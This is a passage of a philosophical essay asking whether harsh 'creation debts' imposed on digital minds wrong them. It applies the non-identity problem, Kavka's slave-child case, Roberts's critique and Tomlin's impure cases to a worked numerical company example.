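# Can harsh creation debts wrong digital minds that would not otherwise exist?

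## Creation debt and the argument that it wrongs no one

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be an artificial intelligence system or a simulation of a biological brain, as long as it has experiences and its life can go well or badly for it. People disagree about whether anyone will ever build one. We assume here that such minds exist and have moral standing, meaning that they have interests of their own that count.

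Creating a digital mind would cost money. The creator, meaning the person or company that pays, might treat this cost as a loan to the mind, which would then owe a "creation debt" from its first moment. The debt might resemble a student loan if the terms were mild, but under harsh terms the mind would hand over nearly everything it earned for as long as it ran.

If the mind objected to the terms of its creation, its creator would reply that nobody would have created it on any other terms and that its life, though poor, is worth living. The creator would conclude that the terms have not made the mind worse off, so it has nothing to complain about. This argument can be called the non-identity defence, after the non-identity problem, the puzzle about human children from which it comes.

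The situation is hypothetical, but some researchers who study it do not consider it remote. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters conducted in February and March 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously, so the dates deserve little weight. The survey's finding about who would make digital minds matters more for the question of debt. Respondents expected companies to be the main producers in the first decade, ahead of governments and universities, and companies generally want a return on what they spend.

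### Why a creator would want its money back

In *How to Pay to Exist* (2010), the economist Robin Hanson noted that a factory that makes creatures must pay for them before they produce any value, so it needs some assurance of repayment. The factory could own the creature as a slave, sell shares in its future income, or build in a strong desire to repay its maker. Or the creature could owe its creation costs and repay them on a schedule, facing "recycling" or sale into slavery if it fell behind. Hanson's main worry about fixed repayments was that they are wasteful, since a rigid schedule would destroy creatures that a more flexible creditor would have kept going. With income shares, the amount owed rises and falls with the creature's income.

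He also expected the terms to be tight. In a companion post, which the blog post *Hanson: Who should exist? And who pays?* (2010) quotes at length, he imagined many competing factories, each free to give its creatures whatever debts or rights it preferred. Most new creatures would "own little surplus relative to their cost", even if nobody was cruel.

A debt contract that worked for one mind could also be applied to a great many copies. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software is quick and easy to copy exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and that manufacturers can keep adding hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it.

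A mind needs some legal standing to owe money in the legal sense. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations already do. They propose this for human safety, arguing that such rights would make a ruinous conflict between humans and AIs less likely. A mind with those rights could keep what it earned, and it could also have creditors.

Hanson knew that many people would recoil. Some libertarians had told him that no person should ever be born with a debt, and he suspected them of "arrogant presumption that our ways must be best". He found it hard to object to whatever mix of debt, shares and other arrangements was most efficient, because any alternative would mean either not creating some creatures that could have paid for themselves or creating some that were a burden on others. This is close to the non-identity defence, but it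 omits the step from the claim that a creature would not otherwise have existed to the claim that it therefore has no complaint. Philosophers had been arguing about that step since at least the early 1980s.

### The non-identity problem

In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Gregory Kavka credited Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with finding the puzzle independently. Parfit named it. His best-known case is about a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start that affects him throughout his life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given her child a much better start.

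Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, showed that it is a mistake to tell the girl that having the baby now will be worse for her child. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm cell, and Parfit thinks it safe to claim that anyone whose parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual date would never have existed. A child born to the same girl years later would have been somebody else. Waiting is better for "her child" if the phrase means whichever child she ends up having, as it can before the birth. After the birth it refers to one boy, and waiting would only have prevented his existence.

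Parfit argues that the girl has not made things worse for her son, whether or not bringing someone into existence can benefit them. If it can, she has benefited him, because his life is worth living, meaning that the good in it outweighs the bad for him. If it cannot, she has neither benefited him nor left him worse off. Yet Parfit still thought, as most people who consider the case do, that it would have been better if she had waited. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living.

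The 14-year-old's case is hard because her son owes his existence to the very decision under criticism, not simply because he did not exist when she made it. Parfit also imagines someone leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child did not exist when the glass was left, but the careless walker has plainly harmed her, because the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt if the glass had been safely buried. Similarly, a company cannot defend its terms just by pointing out that the mind did not exist when it set them. It needs the much stronger claim that this mind would never have existed on better terms.

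Parfit first suggested comparing the outcomes instead of looking for someone who is worse off. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. This principle accounts for the case of the 14-year-old, but it is less useful for an indebted mind. It implies that the outcome is worse without showing that the boy himself has a complaint, and the question here is whether the indebted mind has one. It also does not apply when the numbers differ, as they do whenever the alternative to creating a mind is creating nothing.

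### Harming, wronging and exploiting

Much of the argument about creation debt turns on keeping apart some words that ordinary speech runs together.

The defence relies on a comparative sense of "harm", in which harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The situation used for comparison is called the baseline, and for harm it is what would have happened without the act. Some philosophers use "harm" more broadly, so that causing someone to be in a bad condition can harm them even if they had no better alternative.

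To wrong someone is to treat them in a way that gives them a justified complaint. We usually harm the people we wrong, but we can harm people without wronging them and wrong them without harming them. A shopkeeper who wins customers by selling better bread harms the baker next door but doesn't wrong him. A reader's comment on Jean Kazez's *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) gives an example of wronging without harm. A flight attendant bars a passenger from boarding purely out of prejudice, and the plane then crashes. The refusal happens to save the passenger's life, so he is better off for it, but it still seems right to say that the attendant wronged him.

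Exploitation is judged by comparing a deal with fair terms, rather than with no deal. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, gives a widely accepted definition: to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, often of their weakness, desperation or ignorance. A doctor who charges an extortionate fee for a life-saving operation exploits the patient, even though the patient would much rather pay than die and may well gain more from the operation than the doctor does. Philosophers call this mutually advantageous exploitation, because both sides are better off than they would be with no deal.

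A creator could therefore show that its terms had not harmed the mind and still be accused of exploiting it. The accusation holds only if a person can justifiably complain about a deal that left them no worse off, which the defence denies.

### Kavka's slave child

Kavka's case brings the 14-year-old's problem closest to creation debt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a wealthy man who offers a couple $50,000 for a child. They sign a binding contract to conceive and bear one and hand it over at birth as his slave. In Kazez's retelling, they want the money for a yacht. The child suffers as a slave, but his life is worth living, as the couple expected. If they had refused the offer and had a baby anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at another moment, and a different child would have been born free.

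Kavka found the couple's conduct outrageous, which seems right. Kazez notes that they did several bad things, including selling a human being, but that the puzzle concerns only their decision to create this child for this future.

Kavka stipulated, as Rendall reports, that the contract leaves the couple no way of freeing the boy, legal or illegal. This keeps attention on their decision to have him. If they could have smuggled him out at the age of five and chose not to, they would plainly have harmed him, since the same boy would have been better off free. Because they can't free him, the only choice left to judge is the original one, in which his alternative to slavery was never existing. Kavka's own explanation of the wrong appeals partly to the unfair terms the couple impose in exchange for giving life.

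A creation debt need not be irrevocable in this way. Unless a contract or law prevents it, a creator that holds the debt can cancel it at any time after the mind begins to run. The slave child's parents have no such option, so in this respect their position is easier to defend than the creator's.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) apply a similar thought to machines. They imagine an owner who spends $1,000 building a robot with a fully human range of thought and feeling, and $10 a month maintaining it. After a couple of years he decides to end its life and spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he calls it an ingrate and says that it owes him its life, that he would never have built it had he expected to pay forever, and that it should be thankful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza call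 this the Objection from Existential Debt. They answer it with the case of two parents who give their son eight happy years and then painlessly kill him so that they can afford a boat. The parents offer the same excuse as the robot's owner, and nobody would accept it. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that a child may in some sense owe his parents his existence, but that this is not "a callable debt".

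They are surely right about Ana and Vijay. But the example only partly applies to creation debt. On the morning of his ninth birthday, the boy would be better off alive than dead, so killing him harms him by the ordinary test, and the non-identity problem doesn't excuse his parents. A company that keeps a mind running and collects most of its wages also claims much less than the right to end its life. It is harder to say whether a debt wrongs the debtor when it comes with existence and leaves the debtor a life it is glad to have.

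### The company case

Suppose a company can create a digital mind that will run for ten years and earn 20 a year above its running costs, or 200 in all. The company decides how much of this to take, and there is no interest. On harsh terms it takes 19 a year, or 190 in all, and the mind keeps 10 over its whole life. On milder terms it takes 12 a year, or 120 in all, and the mind keeps 80. The mind's life is worth living on either terms. These figures measure only money, and much of what makes its life good or bad may have nothing to do with money.

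The company's gain depends on the cost of creation, which is 100 in the cheap version and 185 in the costly version. Everything else is the same in both.

| | Creation costs 100 | Creation costs 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh terms (19 a year) | Company gains 90, mind keeps 10 | Company gains 5, mind keeps 10 |
| Milder terms (12 a year) | Company gains 20, mind keeps 80 | Company loses 65, mind keeps 80 |

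In the cheap version, the company would recover the 100 it spent by taking 10 a year. The harsh terms take 19 a year, which earns it a further 90, so nearly half of the yearly payment is hard to describe as recovering a cost. In the costly version, the company must take 18.50 a year to break even, and the harsh terms take only slightly more than that. After the cost of creation is paid, the mind's work yields a surplus of 100 in the cheap version and 15 in the costly one. The harsh terms give the company nine tenths of the surplus in the cheap version and one third in the costly one.

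Under harsh terms, the mind's life is the same in both versions. It does the same work, pays 19 a year and ends with 10. If the company wrongs it in the cheap version but not in the costly one, the reason must be what the company could have afforded to do instead.

### The defence in five steps

Laid out in full, the company's defence of the harsh terms goes as follows.

1. Without the harsh terms, the mind would not exist.
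2. The mind's life is worth living.
3. So the harsh terms leave the mind no worse off.
4. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves that person worse off.
5. So the harsh terms do not wrong the mind.

The opening claim is about what the company would otherwise have done. In the costly version, the claim has an obvious basis, since the company would have lost 65 on the milder terms. In the cheap version, the company would still have made a profit of 20 on those terms, so it has to do more to support the claim.

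The company case includes the assumption that the mind's life is worth living. Outside that example, the claim would need evidence about the mind's welfare. Caviola and Saad's respondents reached no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive.

The inference to "no worse off" needs some view about comparing a life with never having lived, but several views support it. Parfit's reasoning about the 14-year-old's son applies whether or not creation can be a benefit. The philosopher David Heyd holds that the comparison makes no sense, so on his view too, the mind cannot be worse off than if it had never existed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Heyd's view also implies that creating someone cannot make things worse for them even when their life is not worth living. Most creators would not want to say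 this openly, and it would leave the mind's welfare with no role in the argument.

The argument's main moral premise is step 4, the claim that an act can wrong someone only if it leaves them worse off. This is related to the person-affecting intuition, which Parfit put as the thought that what is bad must be bad for someone. The intuition is attractive and rarely gives the wrong answer in daily life, because most people with a real grievance are worse off for what somebody did to them. The case of the prejudiced flight attendant is one reason to doubt that people who are wronged are always worse off.

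Some philosophers, including David Boonin, accept this conclusion. Boonin holds that the choice in cases such as the slave child's is not morally wrong, so long as the resulting life is no worse than no life at all. He thinks nearly everyone judges otherwise because we are so used to finding that people who fare badly have been made worse off by someone that we cannot keep the exception clearly in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia disputes this explanation because people who have kept the distinction between faring badly and being made worse off firmly in mind for decades still judge the choices wrong. That reply has some force, but a habit of judgment can persist after people discover that it misfires, much as an optical illusion persists for someone who has measured the lines.

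The conclusion is also only that the company has not wronged this mind. The company may still have wronged other people, such as workers whose wages fall because indebted minds will do their jobs for less, and it may have passed up the chance to create a different mind with a better life.

Defenders of sweatshops reason in the same way. They argue that a low wage does not wrong the worker because the factory would not have hired her at a higher one and the job is better than her alternatives. Both defences use no deal as the baseline. The sweatshop defence also relies on what philosophers call the nonworseness claim, which holds that if it is permissible not to deal with someone, a deal that benefits them and has their consent cannot be wrong. Unlike the worker, however, the mind did not agree to its terms.

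## Does the mind's existence depend on the harsh terms?

The defence begins with the claim that the mind would not exist without the harsh terms. This is true in one sense if the company would have created nothing on milder terms. But the 14-year-old's son depends on his mother's early pregnancy in a much stronger way. She could not have had him at 25, however much she wanted to, whereas the company could have run the same mind on better terms but preferred not to.

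### Acts that decide who exists

*Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* (Wolf 2009) discusses two medical programmes that Parfit imagined and that illustrate the difference. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for Condition J, which would leave the child with a handicap, and give a simple treatment that prevents it. In the second, they test women who hope to conceive for Condition K, which would cause the same handicap. Condition K cannot be treated but always disappears within two months, so the doctors advise women who have it to delay conceiving. Either programme would result in 1,000 healthy births a year instead of 1,000 impaired ones, but there is money for only one.

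If the government cancels the tests for condition J, each impaired child could have been healthy, because treatment would have reached the same foetus. If it cancels the tests for condition K, the impaired children could not have been born healthy, since their mothers would have waited and had other children instead. Parfit thought this difference did not matter morally. The non-identity defence works only if it matters a great deal, and if creating a mind on harsh terms is like the decision not to wait.

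Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, uses the phrase "identity-fixing act" for a choice that determines who will exist. The timing of conception is such a choice because it settles which sperm meets which egg. For a digital mind, the nearest equivalent is the choice of a program and a starting state, meaning the data the program starts from. The contract is part of neither, so the company could start the same program from the same state, on the same machine at the same moment, whether the contract specifies 19 a year or 12. The two lives would soon diverge, since a mind with more money would do different things, but the same child's life would also differ between a rich household and a poor one.

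Some people would count two runs of one program as two different minds. That doesn't help the company, because the comparison is between two ways a single run could have gone. Wolf takes a much looser view of identity, on which the same child can be born impaired or healthy, and he concludes that the non-identity problem doesn't arise even for human children. His view is contested, but the indebted mind's complaint doesn't depend on it.

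The terms could still affect who exists if the creator built them into the program. Hanson suggested giving creatures a strong desire to repay their makers. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry especially about the temptation to make AI "preinstalled with the desire to cheerfully sacrifice itself" for its creators. A mind without that desire would start from a different state, and if the desire were central enough, it might be a different mind. The company could then truthfully say that this mind could not have existed without wanting to pay. But the company could have created a mind that wanted to hand over 19 a year and then taken only 12 from it.

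The terms might also influence which program the company picks. Suppose it would run a mind suited to accounting on harsh terms, but one suited to design on milder terms. This looks more like the 14-year-old's choice, because milder terms would have led to a different mind existing. But the company could still have run the accounting mind on milder terms. It would not have done so because, on those terms, it preferred the design mind.

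### A creator's own unwillingness

In *Why Wear Blinders?*, Roberts (2019) uses a hypothetical case to test whether a creator can excuse its conduct by pointing to what it would otherwise have done. Warren is about to produce a child by in vitro fertilisation. His sperm and a donor's egg are in a dish, moments from fertilisation, when he adds a chemical that he knows will impair the child, perhaps because someone has paid him $100 to do it. If he had not added the chemical, he would have thrown the contents of the dish away. The child, Percy, has a life worth living, and he would never have existed if Warren had not done exactly what he did.

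Warren can give the full non-identity defence, yet he could also have left the chemical out and let fertilisation go ahead. Roberts compares him with Boonin's character Wilma, who has a condition that will make any child she conceives now incurably blind. If Wilma first took pills for two months, she could conceive a sighted child, but it would be a different child. For the blind child, the only options are blindness or no existence, while Warren had a third option that would have been better for Percy. Roberts accepts that Wilma does nothing wrong, but she finds the same verdict on Warren "irredeemably implausible".

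Roberts argues that the defence asks what the agent *would* have done when it should ask what the agent *could* have done. She imagines a doctor who can give you medicine A, medicine B or no treatment. He gives you A, which saves your life but leaves you much diminished. B would have restored you to full health. When you complain, he says that if he hadn't given you A, he would have walked out of the hospital out of pique and you would have died. That may be true, but Roberts replies that "the world, not the doctor, determines what the doctor's options are."

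She therefore measures harm against the options open to the agent, so an act can harm someone if the agent could have left that same person better off. On this test, the harsh terms in the company case harm the mind, which keeps 10 when it could have kept 80. The milder terms are still an option even though the company has no interest in them.

Unlike the doctor, the company can reply that it was free not to act, since creating no mind at all would have been acceptable. The doctor had no right to walk out, so he is excusing himself by pointing to something worse he might have done. Warren's case partly answers this reply, because he too was free to throw the dish away, and what he did still looks wrong. But Warren damaged a child's body for $100, and a company with a large investment at stake may have better reasons. Roberts herself distinguishes harming from wronging, and says that moving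 from the first to the second means taking all kinds of trade-offs into account. Her argument shows that the harsh terms can harm the mind, which the defence denies, but it doesn't settle whether the company was entitled to impose them.

It is also odd for someone making a decision to treat it as a fixed fact. A government considering a ban on harsh debts has to predict what companies will do, and may have to take their unwillingness to offer milder terms as given. But if one of a company's directors proposes 12 a year, the others can object that it would lose money, but they can't sensibly object that it is impossible because they are about to vote against it.

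A creator could try to defend itself without claiming anything about what it would otherwise have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds a suggestion in Heyd's work that control over whether someone exists is enough. On this view, a couple who could have had the same child in better circumstances cannot have made things worse for the child if they were also free not to have the child at all. This would protect the company, but it would also protect Warren and a company that took nearly all of a mind's earnings and destroyed them. And it covers only the decision to create the mind, because once the mind is running, the company can no longer choose never to have created it.

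### Harsh by choice and harsh by necessity

In both versions of the company case, the company takes 190, but it could have taken only enough to cover its costs without losing money. Anything beyond that is harshness by choice, which amounts to 90 in the cheap version and only 5 in the costly one.

Roberts's test alone doesn't separate the versions. In the costly version, a company with money in the bank could still offer the milder terms and lose 65, so the harsh terms again leave the mind with 70 less than it could have had. The versions differ in the company's reason for refusing the milder terms. Avoiding a loss of 65 is a much better reason than wanting a gain of 90 instead of 20.

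In Roberts's example of strict necessity, a fertility treatment has a bad side effect for the child, but that child could never exist without the treatment. A digital mind would be in a comparable position if it earned 20 a year and had to spend 19 of that on the hardware it ran on. It would be as poor as the indebted mind, but because of the cost of staying in existence rather than because of a creditor. The cost of creating a mind is different, because the company has already spent that money by the time the mind earns anything, and the mind can keep running whether or not the company ever gets it back.

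In one intermediate case, the company has no money of its own, and lenders will fund the costly version only if the company promises them 18.50 a year from the mind's wages. The company cannot make the lenders accept less, much as a doctor cannot supply medicine B when the pharmacy has run out, so it can honestly say that it had no milder terms to offer. That is a good excuse for the company, but the lenders still have to justify their own terms, because at least some of them could have accepted a smaller return.

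Competition can also turn the cheap version into the costly one. If companies keep adding minds for as long as earnings exceed costs, the minds will compete for work and their wages will fall. Eventually a mind's lifetime earnings may barely cover what it cost to make. No single company could then offer generous terms without losing money, although the companies together could have stopped adding minds sooner. Roberts suggests that when a group could have done more for someone, this may be enough, depending on the details, for one member's participation to count as harming that person. If so, the fact that no company could afford better terms on its own might be a poor excuse for the industry as a whole.

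### The can't-expect-better problem

The company might argue from probability instead. The usual account of the slave child is only that he was very unlikely to have been born free, not that he couldn't have been. In *The Non-identity Fallacy*, Roberts (2007) calls arguments of this kind the "can't-expect-better" problem. Their premise is that any particular person was unlikely to come into existence, and their conclusion is that an earlier wrong act therefore did not harm that person.

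She thinks they rest on a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains her view, no law of physics stopped the couple from turning down the contract and conceiving at exactly the moment they did. The boy, whom the entry names Harry, would then have been free. Just before the couple decided, it was extremely unlikely that they would conceive him whether or not they signed, because they had no idea which sperm would meet which egg in either case. If he did come into existence, he would be much better off free.

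To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the company must settle the terms before it picks a starting state at random from a million possibilities. Each possible mind then has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, whichever terms the company chooses. Its expected share, meaning what it would keep multiplied by its chance of existing, is 0.00001 on the harsh terms and 0.00008 on the milder ones. The milder terms therefore give every possible mind an expected share eight times as large.

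The mistake is to compare an actual result with an expected one. After the draw, a particular mind exists and keeps 10, whereas it could have expected only 0.00008 on the milder terms. Comparing these figures makes the harsh terms look like an enormous favour to that mind. Roberts points out that such comparisons can contradict one another. If a patient has poor chances with either of two medicines, whichever one happens to save her will look better than the other, because her actual recovery exceeds what she could have expected from the medicine she didn't take.

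Her argument exposes the error but creates another problem. Before the draw, each possible mind's expected loss from the harsh terms is only 0.00007. If that is how we measure the harm, it seems far too small to explain why imposing those terms would be a serious wrong. The same problem arises with Harry, whose chance of existing was so low that his expected loss from the contract was close to nothing.

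Another objection is that the couple may have been unwilling to have any child without the contract, in which case Harry had no chance of being born free. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the reply that this may accurately predict what the couple would have done, but has no bearing on whether they made Harry worse off. This reply is the same argument as the one about the doctor, so it is only as strong as that one.

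A company creating a digital mind usually doesn't have to leave to chance which mind it creates. It can save a starting state, look at it, and then decide on what terms to run it, whereas Harry's parents could not have identified the moment that would produce him, let alone arranged to repeat it. If the company chooses the milder terms, it can be almost certain of creating the same mind that it would have created on the harsh ones. The expected loss to that mind is then nearly the full 70, and the argument from probability does not reduce it further.

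### Collecting from a mind that already exists

The company also makes decisions after the mind begins to run. In the fourth year, for instance, the mind has earned its 20 and the company takes 19. If the company waived that payment, the same mind would be 19 better off. The non-identity problem does not arise here, because the comparison is between two ways an existing person's life could continue.

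That doesn't show that taking the payment is wrong. A homeowner is also worse off each time she makes a mortgage payment, and the bank doesn't wrong her by accepting it. But if she asks why she should pay, the bank can answer that she borrowed the money. The company needs a similar reason why this mind owes this amount, and the fact that the mind would not otherwise exist isn't enough to provide one.

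Tomlin discusses cases in which a plan and the acts that carry it out seem to deserve different moral verdicts. In one, a commander orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. If they lay 1,000 or more, families will leave the area, and different children will later be born as a result. The soldiers lay all 2,000 mines, and years later each mine seriously wounds a child. None of these children would have existed without the order, so the commander can say that it made none of them worse off. The soldiers can't say this about their own acts, because if Soldier 1173 had not laid his mine, the other 1,999 would still have driven the families away. The same children would have been born, and one of them would have escaped injury.

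Tomlin calls this an "impure" non-identity case. Each act harms someone, but the whole set of acts harms no one. In a "pure" case, such as the 14-year-old's, the child would not have existed without the act that makes the child's life worse.

The company's plan resembles the commander's order, and the yearly payments resemble the mines. The analogy is imperfect because, without the order, a different group of uninjured children would have lived, whereas the alternative to an indebted mind may be no mind at all. But Tomlin's central point still applies. Someone's existence can depend on a course of action without depending on every act within it. The mind's existence depends on the company's decision to start the program, but not on the payment in the fourth year.

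In the landmine case, the commander and the soldiers are different people, whereas the company both makes the plan and carries it out. Tomlin also discusses a case of this kind, in which the head of a company with two factories, each beside a different lake, considers firing the staff who monitor pollution. Each monitor would find a better job and move to the lake beside the other factory, and these changes would affect which children they had. The firing at each factory would harm the child who grew up by its lake, but the policy as a whole would harm nobody, because without it neither child would have been born. If harm is harder to justify than creating someone who is less well off than another person would have been, she could find that the policy is permissible even though every act needed to carry it out is impermissible.

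Tomlin doesn't think one rule settles all such cases. Some people may conclude that the difference between harming a person and creating a worse-off one can't matter so much morally. For those who keep the distinction, he suggests asking whether the acts make sense individually or only together. If ten people's acts each produce 20 units of good, each act can be judged separately. But if the acts produce 200 units when all ten people take part and nothing otherwise, it is more reasonable to judge the costs together too.

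We can sort the payments in the same way. In the cheap version, the first five bring in 95 and the sixth takes the company past the 100 it spent. The last four are profit, and it is hard to see why the company should be able to treat them as part of a package it needed to create the mind. In the costly version, the first nine payments bring in only 171, so the company needs 14 of the 19 from the tenth to reach 185, and from its point of view all ten belong together.

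But they belong together only as a way of repaying the company. In Tomlin's example, there is no good at all unless everyone takes part. The non-identity defence relies on the good of the mind's worthwhile life, which begins before the first payment and would continue if the company never collected anything.

### The reply from commitment

The company will answer that it would not have created the mind if it had been unable to collect the debt. It will say that the creation and the debt were a single arrangement, so the mind can't accept one and reject the other. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a similar defence of eating humanely raised meat. A steer that grazes happily on lush hills would never have existed if the rancher had not planned to slaughter it, so its good life and its death seem inseparable. They are unsure how well this defence works for animals, and they reject it for AI with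 human-like minds.

The reply conflates collecting the payments with expecting to collect them. Suppose the directors create the mind, confident that they will collect 19 a year for ten years, but cancel the rest after the first payment. The same mind exists, and it keeps 181 instead of 10. Its existence depended on what the directors expected at the start, so the other nine payments were not needed to bring it about.

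A better version of the reply is that if creators regularly forgave these debts, nobody would expect to recover the cost of creating a mind, so nobody would pay it. A creator that collects therefore helps maintain a practice on which the existence of digital minds depends. People similarly defend enforcing ordinary loans by arguing that if courts let off every sympathetic debtor, sympathetic people would find it hard to borrow.

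But ordinary borrowers benefit from living where lenders expect repayment, because they may want to borrow again. A mind in its seventh year gains nothing from the policy, since it already exists. The policy helps bring other minds into existence, but it is hard to argue that they are owed this. Roberts holds that a loss someone suffers by never existing has no moral significance. A creator may still value a world with more minds in it. That would be a reason to ask an existing mind to pay for the creation of others, but it would not show that the existing mind has no complaint.

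The company has a stronger claim on its own behalf, because it spent 100 or 185 expecting to get the money back. This claim deserves some weight, especially in the costly version. In the cheap version, the company recovers its spending by the sixth payment, and after that it can appeal only to the profit it hoped for.

Announcing a policy in advance can sometimes justify an act that would otherwise seem harsh. A teacher who sets a clear deadline may refuse a late essay, partly because the students knew about the deadline and could plan for it. The mind had no such chance to plan. The benefits of a policy also don't always justify the acts that fulfil it. A farmer who announces that he will shoot trespassers might keep everyone off his land for years without firing a shot, but this would not entitle him to shoot the first child who wandered in.

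If creators could justify a condition just by insisting on it beforehand, they could justify far more than debt. A company might be willing to create a mind only if it could broadcast the mind's private thoughts to amuse its subscribers. The mind's life could still be worth living, and the company could reply that it would not have created the mind otherwise. Ana and Vijay, the parents who kill their son when he is nine, could say the same. If collecting a creation debt is acceptable, it must be because of features of the debt itself, such as what it repays and how much it leaves the debtor.

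### Irrevocable contracts and the sale of the debt

Before starting the mind, a company could install software that deducts 19 a year and that nobody can switch off. The company would then make one decision instead of ten, and there would be no later point at which it could have shown mercy but chose not to.

Tomlin considers a similar change to the landmine case. Instead of ordering 2,000 soldiers to lay the mines, the commander presses a button that releases all the mines. This single act both determines which children are born and causes their injuries, so it harms none of them in the comparative sense. Tomlin doubts that replacing an order with a button could matter so much. He asks whether the commander would have reason to prefer the button even if it injured one extra child. Just as strangely, the company might do better, morally, to impose an irrevocable debt of 19.50 a year than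 a cancellable one of 19, although the mind would keep 5 instead of 10 and have no hope of relief.

The deduction software also differs from the button. The mines affect who is born because they drive families away, but the software doesn't bring anyone into existence, and the company could have started the same mind without it. So installing it is another choice between better and worse terms for the same mind. If the company later says it can't stop the payments, it is like a driver who disables his own brakes and then says he couldn't stop. The slave child's parents can't free him either, but he would almost certainly not have existed without their contract.

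The company has a better excuse if lenders demanded an irrevocable contract and it had no other way to raise the money. But this excuses only the terms the lenders demanded. If they needed a guarantee of 18.50 a year, their demand doesn't explain why the company made 19 irrevocable.

Selling the debt raises a different difficulty, because it can make harsh terms that the company chose but did not need necessary for the buyer to break even. Suppose that in the cheap version the company takes the first payment and then sells the other nine, worth 171 in all, to an investment fund for 160. The company has received 179 for an outlay of 100, and it has no further dealings with the mind. The fund must collect about 17.80 a year to get its money back.

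This necessity results from the price the fund paid. It paid 160 because it expected to collect 19 a year. If it had expected 12, the nine payments would have totalled 108, and it would have offered less than that. The fund also cannot use the non-identity defence, because the mind was already running when it bought the debt. It could claim some credit for the mind's existence only if it had promised beforehand to buy the debt and the company had relied on that promise. It would then be in much the same position as a lender.

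The sale may also weaken the company's own defence. A person's part in a harm is usually easier to justify when someone else carries out the final act. Selling a gun to a person who might misuse it, for example, isn't as bad as directly risking the same harm. Tomlin argues that the opposite is true in impure cases, because the more independently the later agents act, the harder it is to treat what they do as part of the plan that brought their victims into existence. A company that collects through a subsidiary under its orders can still present creation and collection as one package. That argument is much less convincing if the company has sold the debt to a fund that makes its own decisions.

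Schwitzgebel and Garza think people who buy and launch an AI, or adopt one from a previous caretaker, take on burdens similar to those of its maker. A fund that owns only a stream of payments is not obviously a caretaker, but it comes much closer to being one if the contract also lets it shut the mind down for falling behind on payments. In either case, the fund bought the debt in good faith and may lose money if the terms turn out to be unfair, but the company sold it those terms.

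## Can a mind be wronged by terms that leave it no worse off?

Even if the company is right that it would have created no mind without the harsh terms, its defence also requires that the terms therefore leave the mind no worse off, and that an act wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off. The first claim is fairly secure. The second is much weaker, and some of the standard ways of defending it work better for human parents than for a company with a contract.

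### Existence as a benefit

Comparing a life with never having lived is awkward because nobody exists on one side of the comparison. If the company had never run the mind, the mind would have had no welfare at all, rather than a welfare of zero. Courts have faced this difficulty in "wrongful life" suits, in which a child, typically one with a congenital disability, seeks damages for burdens that result from his own creation (Shiffrin 1999, *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*). Most of these suits have failed. Magnusson (2019), in *Children’s rights and the non-identity problem*, reports that judges have typically refused to find an injury because they would have to weigh the child's life against no life at all.

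Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, argued that causing someone to exist with a life worth living benefits them, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. He called this an existential benefit. Someone who receives an ordinary benefit, such as a scholarship, would have been worse off without it, but without an existential benefit there would have been nobody to be worse off. It counts as a benefit because of what the life contains for the person who lives it. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, also argued that we can benefit or harm someone by bringing her into existence.

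Parfit wanted to use the idea of existential benefits to replace the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. If existential benefits count, a choice can be wrong because it gives people smaller benefits than other people would have received. He gave weight to how much each person gets as well as to the total, so large benefits to individuals could outweigh tiny gains spread over a vast population. A company that can copy its minds might run a million of them, each with almost nothing left after its payments, but on this view it could not defend the plan simply by adding up their small surpluses.

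However, none of this gives the indebted mind a complaint of its own. If anything, it helps the company, which can now claim that it took nothing from the mind and also gave it something good.

Hurley and Weinberg (2015) argue in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* that a benefit doesn't generally cancel a complaint about the terms attached to it. They compare morality with the law of negligence. If a prejudiced attendant kept a passenger off a flight that then crashed, the airline would still be liable for his humiliation and distress, even though the refusal saved his life. On their view, to wrong someone is to violate a claim they have on us, and a person can keep that claim even after we have done them a favour.

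The company will answer that the airline had no idea the plane would crash. A surgeon who removes a bursting appendix knows beforehand that the operation will do the patient more good than harm, and most people accept this as a justification for the pain. The company likewise knew that the mind's life would be worth living. But to use this answer, it must show that its position is like the surgeon's, and the two differ in important ways. Woollard's *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* points out that the patient will suffer badly if the surgeon does nothing, whereas people who never come to exist don't suffer at all. So the company, unlike the surgeon, didn't save anyone from a worse fate by creating the mind.

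### Harm without a loss

Woollard uses a case that doesn't involve future people to show that an act can harm someone without leaving them worse off. Adam and Barney both want Victor dead. Barney is about to shoot Victor, and Adam cannot stop him, but Adam wants the revenge for himself, so he shoots Victor first. Victor would have died anyway, yet we are strongly inclined to say that Adam harmed him.

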